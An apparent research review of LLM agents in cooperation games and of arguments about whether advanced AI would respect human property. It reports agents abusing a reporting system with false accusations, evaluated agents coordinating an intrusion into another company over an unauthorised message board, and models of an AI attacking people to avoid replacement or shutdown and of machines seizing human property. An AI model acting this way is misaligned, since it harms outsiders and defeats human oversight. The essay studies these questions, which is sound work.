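In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), an early study, Vallinder and Hughes had twelve copies of one model play a version of the donation game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of twelve rounds, half of the agents could give away any part of what they had, and the recipients got double that amount. No two agents met twice, but a donor saw what the recipient had last given and to whom, what that earlier recipient had given before that, and so on, going back up to three rounds. After the twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote strategies after reading the survivors'. This continued for ten generations, with five runs per model.

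Everyone would finish with 10 units if nobody gave anything, while the average would double in nearly every round and reach 30,720 if everyone always gave everything. Societies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer over the generations, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and OpenAI's GPT-4o gave less and less. One GPT-4o agent in the first generation planned to open with a gift of 20%, and one in the tenth planned to open with 6%. One Claude agent from each of the same generations planned to open with 40% and 62%, respectively.

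Even Claude's societies did not develop cooperation in two of the five runs. Average gifts in the first generation were 44% and 47% in those two runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the others. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum level of initial cooperation, much as reciprocators need a minimum share of the population, but five runs are too few to establish this.

It is also unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. In its best run, the survivors became more generous in six of the generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Generosity could therefore have grown because of how Claude rewrites the strategies it reads, even if generous agents had no advantage. Putting new agents into an unchanging population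 would separate the two effects.

In a second version, donors could also give up some of their own wealth to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished recipients this way in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents did so in only 0.06% of encounters, but their societies became richer on average. The threat of punishment may have been enough to cause this, or the later runs may have gone better by chance. Each society contained copies of only one model, and newer models have since replaced all three.

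### When the game may end soon

A direct test of whether models respond to incentives is to change the continuation probability *w*. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, did this in tournaments modelled on Axelrod's, with his payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two copies each of two language models and ten classic strategies played each other, and the successful ones multiplied over five phases. The table shows how often the more advanced models cooperated:

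| Chance that the match ends after a round | *w* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation only if *w* is at least 2/3, so Gemini's play matched the theory. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperation was least rewarding and had died out by the third phase of that tournament. Gemini finished with 16 of the 24 places.

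Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning and not just remembering, because the literature contained no guidance on how they should play each other when the ending was uncertain. When the match was likely to end soon, Gemini mentioned this in nearly all of the sampled explanations. But the prompts used the standard payoffs and asked for C or D, and GPT-4o mini sometimes named the prisoner's dilemma in its explanations. Textbooks include the advice to defect in a single round as well as tit-for-tat. The results are therefore evidence that the models don't always repeat one famous strategy, but the models may still have recalled the right advice for each case. The researchers also ran each condition only once.

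In a later study, *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that cooperation between fixed partners was nearly the same whether *w* was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. This does not show that models ignore the future, because all three values are well above the threshold, which is 1/2 for the study's prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A player who understood the incentives perfectly would also have cooperated in each case. Testing whether models ignore the future would require values below 1/2.

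Models also differ in how they treat a known last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, most of which lasted exactly ten rounds. In the cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds, stayed above 54% through the ninth round, and never cooperated in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost every first round and still in 57% of last rounds, whereas people typically cooperate in 10–20% of last rounds.

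I doubt that Affonso's results show that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, as he suggests it may. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after a defection. It played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect, so it may have been treating the tenth round like the ninth. Even if Claude Sonnet 4.5 values cooperation for its own sake, a one-line instruction can override that. Tewolde and colleagues found that it consistently defected in single-round games when the prompt told it to maximise its own points, although it cooperated nearly as often as Opus 4.6 in Affonso's games.

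### Whether reasoning makes models free-ride

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with ordinary models in a game about contributing to a common project. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens apiece and chose to join either a group that allowed punishments and rewards or one that did not. Each group's contributions grew by 60% before its members shared them equally. If all seven were in one group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

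| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

The prompts did not mention a goal, so the free riders were not following an instruction to be selfish. But the last two rows complicate the claim that reasoning causes free riding, because o3-mini contributed more on average when it reasoned more. It also punished more, and its agents earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The ordinary models kept contributions up mostly with rewards, whereas people had punished more than they rewarded.

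Newer results suggest that models without reasoning can defect as readily as models with it. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. In single-round games, all but the oldest model, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models without reasoning defect because developers now train them on text produced by reasoning models. The prompts also told every model to maximise its own points, which in a single round means defecting.

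In Affonso's data, the company that made a model predicts its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability does. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. At OpenAI it fell from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while at Google it rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. The comparison is rough, because the cheaper models mostly played each other and many of the leading ones played only against fixed strategies, once per game and opponent. Still, such large changes within one company suggest that these tendencies come from training. If a shop replaces its AI purchasing agent with the next version, the new one may treat suppliers quite differently.

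*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (October 2026) tested some of the newest models. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol became much less willing to give up resources for another agent when the prompt described repeated evaluation. An agent that expected its copies to choose as it did would have had a particularly good reason to cooperate in that setting, so the model does not seem to reason this way. The study attributes the model's cooperation to a mixture of concern for others and self-interest.

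### Repetition works better than reputation

Tewolde and colleagues used four games to compare several arrangements that might make models cooperate even if they defect in a single round. One is a mediator, a third party that players can let choose for them under a published rule. Another is a contract, in which players agree on payments that depend on what each does. The table gives the players' average gains, where 0% is the result if everyone defects and 100% is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the outcome if users keep switching to the models that earn most.

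| Arrangement | Gains with six models equally common | Gains after selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with a record of their own past actions | 32% | not calculated |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Selection lowers cooperation in single rounds but raises it almost to the maximum when the same partners keep meeting, as the theory of direct reciprocity predicts.

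Indirect reciprocity works much less well. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history, so a good reputation did not help the player who had it. Information about earlier partners reduced cooperation further, even though an observer needs it to recognise a justified refusal. Vallinder and Hughes had found the opposite with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose societies cooperated less when donors saw only one step of the record. The newer models may have trouble using long records. Tewolde and colleagues also found that reputation worked better when the models saw fewer past rounds, and *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall reduced cooperative intent in repeated games with a 99% chance of another round.

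The models' explanations suggest that they were not following norms in Bicchieri's sense, which depend on what people think others expect of them. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs and by strategic equilibrium, and almost never by conformity to a social norm. An agent that reasons this way might keep its promises to Ann only as long as it expected to deal with her again.

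### Disguised games and changed prompts

Researchers rename the moves in famous games to try to prevent models from recognising the games. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the moves blue and yellow and never names the game. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) uses green and brown, with payoffs of 10, 7, 0 and 0. These payoffs weaken the dilemma, because a player whose neighbour chooses brown gets 0 whichever colour they choose.

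Renaming the moves probably does little to disguise the game. Affonso labelled them with neutral letters such as J and F, which changed from trial to trial. The Gemini 3 models still wrote about "trust" and "reputation" in the early rounds and switched to words such as "defect" in the tenth. They had apparently recognised the game's structure from the payoffs alone, as a person who had studied game theory could.

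Changing the game itself disguises the prisoner's dilemma better. One of the four games that Tewolde and colleagues used was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the player who named the lower price gets that price plus $2, and the other player gets the lower price minus $2. Both do well if both name $5, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, and this reasoning leads them down to $2. The models performed best in the prisoner's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma and the common-project game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often defected in the first round, even with a fixed partner and with nothing yet to retaliate for.

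This suggests that models partly rely on having read that it is wise to begin the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating. But the other two games are also harder, since one has more options and the other has more players. A fairer test would compare two equally difficult games, one famous and one invented.

Results can also depend on the prompt. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes a check that keeps the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma the same while changing the agent's persona, the wording of the instructions and the format of its memory, with 30 runs of each variant. Most of the studies above did much less. Affonso planned to add cover stories and different goals but did not run them on a large scale. Until someone does, his percentages describe only how models behave under one kind of prompt.

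### Penalties that agents turn against each other

Reports and bans could give models a reason to cooperate, which they lack in single encounters. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* tested this in three simulated settings, where agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots for users' votes, or fished in a shared lake. Half of the agents in each run were bad. In some runs, the researchers gave the bad agents no instruction to misbehave and only trained them further on bad medical advice or insecure code, which makes a model more likely to misbehave in unrelated tasks.

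Under the simplest rule, any report removed the agent it named. Bad agents then reported innocent competitors, and in the marketing and chatbot settings the rule removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the agents with the harmful extra training mostly reported truthfully. A marketer gains votes by removing any rival, but a fisher gains most by removing those who take too many fish. This difference between settings is the best evidence in these studies that models respond to incentives, because nobody had trained these agents to misuse reports and the settings are not famous games with a known solution.

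A small model that checked each report helped, but false reporters could simply try again. Removing anyone whose report failed the check stopped this, but it also expelled good agents for honest mistakes. The next version gave each agent a reliability score of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

where *v* is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed and *f* the number it has rejected. A new agent therefore starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total against the accused, and the checker looks at the case only when that total reaches 2/3.

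An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true and false reports. The researchers' solution was to make each false report count for more than the last. The table shows the score of an agent that files equal numbers of each, if the first false report counts three times as much as a true one:

| Reports of each kind | Equal weights | Every false report counts 3 | False reports count 3, 6, 9 and so on |
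|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

With a score of 0.07, the agent would have to report the same target ten times before anyone checked, unless others reported that target too. An agent that makes one honest mistake loses some influence but stays in the system and can slowly recover.

The version with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. On a measure where removing agents at random scores 1 and higher is better, its lowest score was 1.77. Removing false reporters scored up to 6.83 against agents prompted to abuse the system, but only 0.72 in its worst case. An operator who does not know what kind of agents to expect should therefore prefer the rising penalties.

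These results measure which agents the system removed, not whether the remaining agents behaved better. The simulated agents also could not return under a new name. In an open market, an agent with a score of 0.07 could do so and reset its score to 2/3.

Some agents cannot learn from a penalty because they keep no memory between tasks. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposed protocol for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, therefore uses penalties partly to limit damage. Sanctions begin with warnings, then limit how often an agent may act, and finally escalate to suspension and bans. Agents and their operators can look up an agent's current status, so an operator can respond even if the agent remembers nothing.

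### When cooperation harms outsiders

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board.

The agents worked together for days, but this does not show that they had norms of reciprocity. If they all wanted the same result, helping each other involved no sacrifice, and their situation was more like Hume's rowing boat than a prisoner's dilemma. Evidence of a norm would be agents giving something up to help others, or penalising those who did not contribute.

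The investigators could not establish how the agents began working together. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, and almost all the data they analysed covered a single week. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but this earlier activity was outside the investigation's agreed scope.

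The agents did not need Hugging Face's future help, and it took no part in their message board. Repeated interaction and reputation within the group would therefore have given the agents no reason to spare it, and could even have made the attack more effective.

Most of the experiments above treat more cooperation as a better result, because their games include nobody outside the group. Vallinder and Hughes recognise the problem and ask how to develop agents that cooperate when this benefits society but refuse to collude against people. A researcher could begin by adding to the donation game a third player who loses 5 points whenever the other two help each other. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, each exchange of help would still earn the pair 4 points, but the total for all three players would fall by 1 point.

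## Would more capable machines have reason to respect human property?

The third player in that game has no way to reward or punish the other two. People could end up in a similar position if machines did nearly all the valuable work and people lived on income from land, shares and savings. They would own things that far more capable agents could use, and might have little to offer in return for being allowed to keep them.

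### Choosing a country to retire in

In 2009, Hanson asked his students what kind of robots they would like to live with. Most wanted robots that were weak, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. Experts he met at a workshop would accept powerful robots but thought it very important for them to have the right values. Hanson believed both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

Hanson compared the choice to moving abroad. Someone who has to leave their country looks for cheap goods, demand for their skills, and little theft or violence. They don't look for stupid, sickly inhabitants, or choose by how people there answer surveys about their values. A retiree can ignore the demand for skills but still needs protection from theft. People living among far more capable machines would be like retirees, so he concluded that they should care mainly about whether the machines keep the law.

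His argument depends on the machines using the same law among themselves as they use with people. Suppose Ben retires to a foreign country where one rule protects everybody's savings. Local people who want to take his savings must weaken the rule that protects their own. If a separate rule covers foreigners' savings, the locals can abolish it without putting their own at risk.

The philosopher David Chalmers had proposed a different ideal, in which people could prove that AI systems would always have benign values and pass them on to any systems they created. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson answered that even attempting this would require strict controls over every later generation. He preferred strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, through which older generations save for themselves and pay younger ones to preserve old loyalties. He expected that if such contracts became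 a deep part of legal practice, later generations would leave them alone for fear of unravelling the contracts that held their own society together.

A reader replied that machines could harm people without breaking any contract. Oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, so machines might vote to remove it from the atmosphere. They could subsidise oxygen for everyone then alive who needed it, and make anyone born later buy it at market prices. Such a law would apply to everybody and leave all property rights intact. A shared law therefore protects people only where machines need the same protections.

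### When machines become obsolete too

Machines might protect retirees if they expected to retire themselves. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, imagines a society of emulations, computer models of particular human brains that typically run a thousand times faster than the originals. After a career that feels like a century or two, an emulation becomes too inflexible to compete with younger minds and retires to run at a slower speed. Retired emulations would share retired people's interest in a stable society. Hanson observes that we rarely kill our retirees and take their property, and thinks it reasonable to hope that emulations would leave people in peace too.

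He thinks the main danger is war or revolution among the emulations, which might go through a few thousand years of history in a few calendar years. If they ran at a thousand times human speed, a person's twenty-year retirement would have to survive 20,000 years of emulation politics.

Matthew Barnett later applied the argument to AI systems in general. Each generation of systems has reason to oppose any norm of taking from old and vulnerable agents, because better systems will overtake it and a later generation will decide what happens to it, as in an overlapping-generations game. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* goes further and proposes giving AI systems wages and property while they still depend on the human economy.

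Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win any war that followed. He thinks the main thing stopping them is that everyone else would then fear being next, and people who fear losing their property stop working and investing.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for episode 48 of the podcast AXRP, objected that Alaskans do useful work, whereas people in this future would do none. Machines could take everything people owned without discouraging production, and still protect the property of useful owners. Assadi replied that a rule protecting only useful owners would not protect the weakest machines for long. They too would eventually stop being useful while still owning what they had earned, and they would have helped establish that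 useless owners lose their property.

It is less clear why anyone would build a machine that keeps its own wages. Assadi expects companies to train systems that willingly hand over most of their earnings, which would give companies a commercial reason to make AI share human aims. Filan answered that a company able to do this could presumably also make the system respect people's property. Assadi thinks early systems may be easy to shape, but their values will drift as some kinds of AI are copied more than others, much as Hanson fears human cultures will. Property law would have to protect people once the original training no longer did.

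### How strong the precedent must be

An illustration with invented numbers shows what the obsolescence argument requires. Suppose a machine would gain 20 points from its share of people's property. If later machines took its own property, it would lose 100 points, which it counts as 90 today because the loss is far off. Let *p* be the amount by which the first taking raises the chance of the second. The machine loses 90*p* on average by setting the precedent, so restraint pays only if

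*p* > 20/90, or about 22%

A machine deciding whether to take human property should count only the risk that its precedent adds. If later machines have a 60% chance of taking the machine's own property after the precedent and a 50% chance without it, the precedent adds 10 percentage points. The machine then gains 20 points of payoff by taking and loses an average of 9, so it does better to take.

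The increase depends on how likely the machine is to become obsolete, and on how much the treatment of people would affect the later treatment of obsolete machines. Multiplying the two gives *p*:

| What the machine expects | Chance of becoming obsolete | Added risk to obsolete machines | *p* | Average loss from taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All machines age, and precedents spread | 90% | 50 points | 45% | 40.5 |
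| Later machines will see people as a special case | 90% | 10 points | 9% | 8.1 |
| Upgrades will usually keep it useful | 20% | 50 points | 10% | 9.0 |

Only the first machine has reason to respect human property. Assadi expects most machines to be in its position, while Filan's objections describe machines like the other two. A machine with less than a 22% chance of becoming obsolete should take the property, even if the precedent means it would certainly lose its own property once it became obsolete.

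The threshold falls if people's property becomes trivial to machines. If the gain is 2 points instead of 20, *p* only has to exceed about 2%. Hanson's emulations could easily buy the rest of the Earth but don't care enough to do it. This indifference may be people's best protection, though it would weaken if machines multiplied until they needed the land.

### When one machine can act alone

The calculation assumes that whoever gains from taking property also bears all the risk. Suppose instead that one machine out of a hundred, acting alone, takes property worth 20 points, and that this raises every machine's risk of a later loss by one percentage point. On average, the thief loses 0.9 points, for a net gain of 19.1 points, while the hundred machines together lose 90.

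A critic raised this objection with Barnett in an online exchange. Barnett answered that a single machine could hardly get away with taking property on that scale, because it would be punished under laws against theft. Machines would have to decide together to take everything people own, he argued, and most of them would expect to be old one day.

This answer works only if machines enforce the law when the victims are people. Each machine could leave the work of catching those thieves to others, which is second-order free riding. Hanson's single law for machines and people makes that less likely, because the police who protect machines from theft would have the same duty to people.

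On AXRP, Filan supposed that each AI had a 0.5% chance of taking some human property. If a hundred AIs decided independently, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would take it, and with five hundred, a 92% chance. Once one had acted, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

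### Machines that never become obsolete

Machines may be able to upgrade themselves indefinitely, or may one day reach the best design that physics allows. Assadi asks why people could not be upgraded too, but Filan thinks designers could build machines to be upgradable, whereas evolution did not build brains that way. Assadi also replies that usefulness depends partly on fashion. A machine that is best at making one kind of children's bracelet may lose its work when children want another kind, however well designed it is.

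A machine that is safe from obsolescence might still need the labour of machines that are not. In Filan's example, the most capable machines make up 60% of the workforce, weaker ones make up 40%, and people do no work. If the strong machines take people's property, the weaker ones may refuse to work for the same pay, fearing that their own property will be taken next. Suppose a strong machine gains 20 points by taking people's property and buys 150 points' worth of work from weaker machines. If their wages rise by 15%, the same work costs it another 22.5 points, which is more than it gained.

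Filan pointed out that strong machines could also seize the weaker ones' computers and use them to run copies of themselves. Americans who conquered Alaska could not so easily use it to make more Americans. Assadi answered that the weaker machines might destroy their own data centre first, and that an economy would always need small, cheap models for simple tasks. Neither could say how hard it would be to break valuable computers in such a future. The threat of a strike also depends on the weaker machines seeing people's fate as a warning, because they will keep working if they regard people as a special case.

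Property rights would not help against a single system that outgrows everyone else and can supply all its own needs, as Assadi accepts. He thinks there is a 5–10% chance that AI research will speed itself up enough to cause an explosive rise in ability. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are personal guesses, and he calls the data behind the first "extremely noisy".

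### Trade as a reason for peace

A machine needs no fear of obsolescence to leave people alone if it profits from dealing with them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, build their case on such trade. They begin with the position under current law, in which an AI is its owner's property. An owner whose AI shares 40% of its goals has reason to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the AI has reason to resist. In their model, an attack means disabling the other side permanently:

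| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People do not attack | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and a capable AI deciding whether to attack each other face a prisoner's dilemma, and they can't repeat it because one attack ends the game. Legal penalties would do little to deter an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off. A promise never to switch it off would not be credible, since people could break it later. A treaty not to attack would not be credible either, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it.

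Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts can enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a vaccine design. In the model, each side gains 3 points per bargain, so after 1,667 bargains each has 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

This total does not discount future gains. Salib and Goldstein say that a discount would generally only increase the number of rounds needed, but if the discount is large enough, no number of rounds will suffice. If *w* is the chance of another bargain after each one, the average total is 3/(1 − *w*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *w* is above 0.9994. At *w* = 0.99, it is 300. The requirement is easier to meet if bargains are frequent. With one a day, a *w* of 0.9994 allows a 20% chance each year that trade will end.

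The new rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into something closer to Hume's rowing boat, where each man rows if he expects the other to. Even when trade is worth enough to make peace an equilibrium, mutual attack remains one too, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 points by attacking and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 points to each side, an AI does better to trade only if it thinks people are more likely to trade than to attack. If trade is worth 10,000, the AI does better to trade as long as it thinks the chance that people will trade is above one in six.

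Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases, each side still had something the other could use.

### When people have nothing to sell

People could still be worth hiring even if machines were better at everything. Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays a slower accountant $300 to do it, because her half-hour is worth $500. An AI might hire people for the same reason, to free its own time for more valuable work.

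But an AI, unlike the lawyer, can copy itself and do several jobs at once. If a copy could do the tax return with $50 of computing power, the accountant would get the job only by charging less than $50, which might not be enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that human labour may lose its value, and that legal rights for AI would then not protect people.

Expecting that day could end the peace earlier. An AI that expects fewer than 1,667 further bargains gains more by attacking now, and people who foresee this gain more by attacking first. Trade can keep the peace only if neither side knows that it will soon stop being useful to the other.

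Assadi's argument is meant to work even after people have become useless, because it depends on the threat machines pose to each other. People might also keep some power to do damage. Assadi notes that insurgents often hurt much stronger opponents, and Salib and Goldstein mention the possibility of a system that would destroy resources valuable to AI if AI took over. If resistance took away 5 of the machine's 20 points in the earlier example, the threshold for *p* would fall from 22% to 17%. But such a threat also gives machines a reason to disarm people before they can carry it out.

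### Where machines might draw the line

The most serious objection to the obsolescence argument is that machines might exclude only people. An old machine would then still count as a machine, so it could infer little about its own future from what happened to people.

Assadi replies that most ways of dividing the world into groups never lead to war. He expects alliances that mix people and machines, and argues that denying rights to AI would itself make "AI versus humans" an obvious division. In 1804, after the slaves of Haiti won their freedom, their leader Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French there.

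He also denies that a large difference in ability is enough to exclude people. A man selling ice cream on a beach does not understand how Amazon organises its business, but Amazon leaves his cart alone because the same law covers both. Filan thought people might seem to advanced machines more like animals than like ice-cream sellers. Assadi answered that people don't trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer, whereas people can.

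Filan's best counterexample is that most people who expect superior machines still eat pigs, though they could spare them to set a good example. Assadi replied that pigs do not observe a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about how AI might treat them. Both points are fair, but people have also killed animals for thousands of years without coming to doubt their own right to life. A group can evidently exclude other kinds of creature from its rules for a long time without endangering its own members.

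### How stronger groups have treated weaker ones

Assadi argues from history that complete expropriation is rare and usually foolish. The table gives his version of five cases, and historians might explain some of them differently.

| Case | What the stronger side did | Assadi's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Mongols in China | Gave up a plan to kill the population and turn the land into pasture | They could tax the farmers instead |
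| Spaniards in Mexico | Made the Aztec royal family Spanish nobles | This made the country easier to govern |
| Bolsheviks in Russia, 1918–21 | Took over industry and requisitioned crops; industrial output fell by 80% | They wrongly expected prosperity without private property |
| United States and the Cherokees | Encouraged them to farm, then took their land | Racism, and too few police to keep settlers out |
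| British settlers in Tasmania | Killed much of the population and removed the survivors | An extreme gap in technology, and no authority to negotiate with |

In China and Mexico, the conquerors held back because the people they conquered were useful to them. That supports Salib and Goldstein's argument from trade, but it is weak evidence of how machines would treat people who produced nothing. The Bolsheviks took from those who grew the food and ran the factories, so the collapse does not show what happens when a state takes only from idle owners. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time.

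The seizure of Cherokee land is the closest test of whether taking from outsiders makes the takers' own property less safe. Assadi thinks Andrew Jackson's government acted against American interests, because other tribes became less willing to trust its promises and the wars with them grew worse. But this harm came from other outsiders. In his account, the settlers do not lose confidence that their own farms are safe, as they would if the obsolescence argument were right.

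Assadi answers that conquerors and conquered did not start within one system of property, whereas machines and people could. The Cherokee case partly supports this. The Cherokees had adopted modern farming and a government much like the American one, but they relied on treaties, which the United States could break without weakening any settler's title. This is the danger of separate law that Hanson's argument is meant to avoid, and it suggests that people would be safer if machines held their wealth under the same deeds and contracts, and in the same companies, as people did.

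A rational conqueror may also take a great deal without taking everything. Before Jackson, Thomas Jefferson's policy was to teach the Cherokees to farm so they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and then obtain the rest through partly forced sales. Assadi considers this policy economically rational, though not necessarily just. Machines that followed it could leave people comfortable on a small fraction of what they had owned.

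Such a loss might not last. Hanson suggests that the economy could double every month once machines did all the work, with the value of assets growing about as fast. At that rate, someone who lost nine-tenths of their wealth would regain the original amount in less than four months. But this growth would not help a person who owned nothing, however well machines respected property, and Hanson warns that people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.
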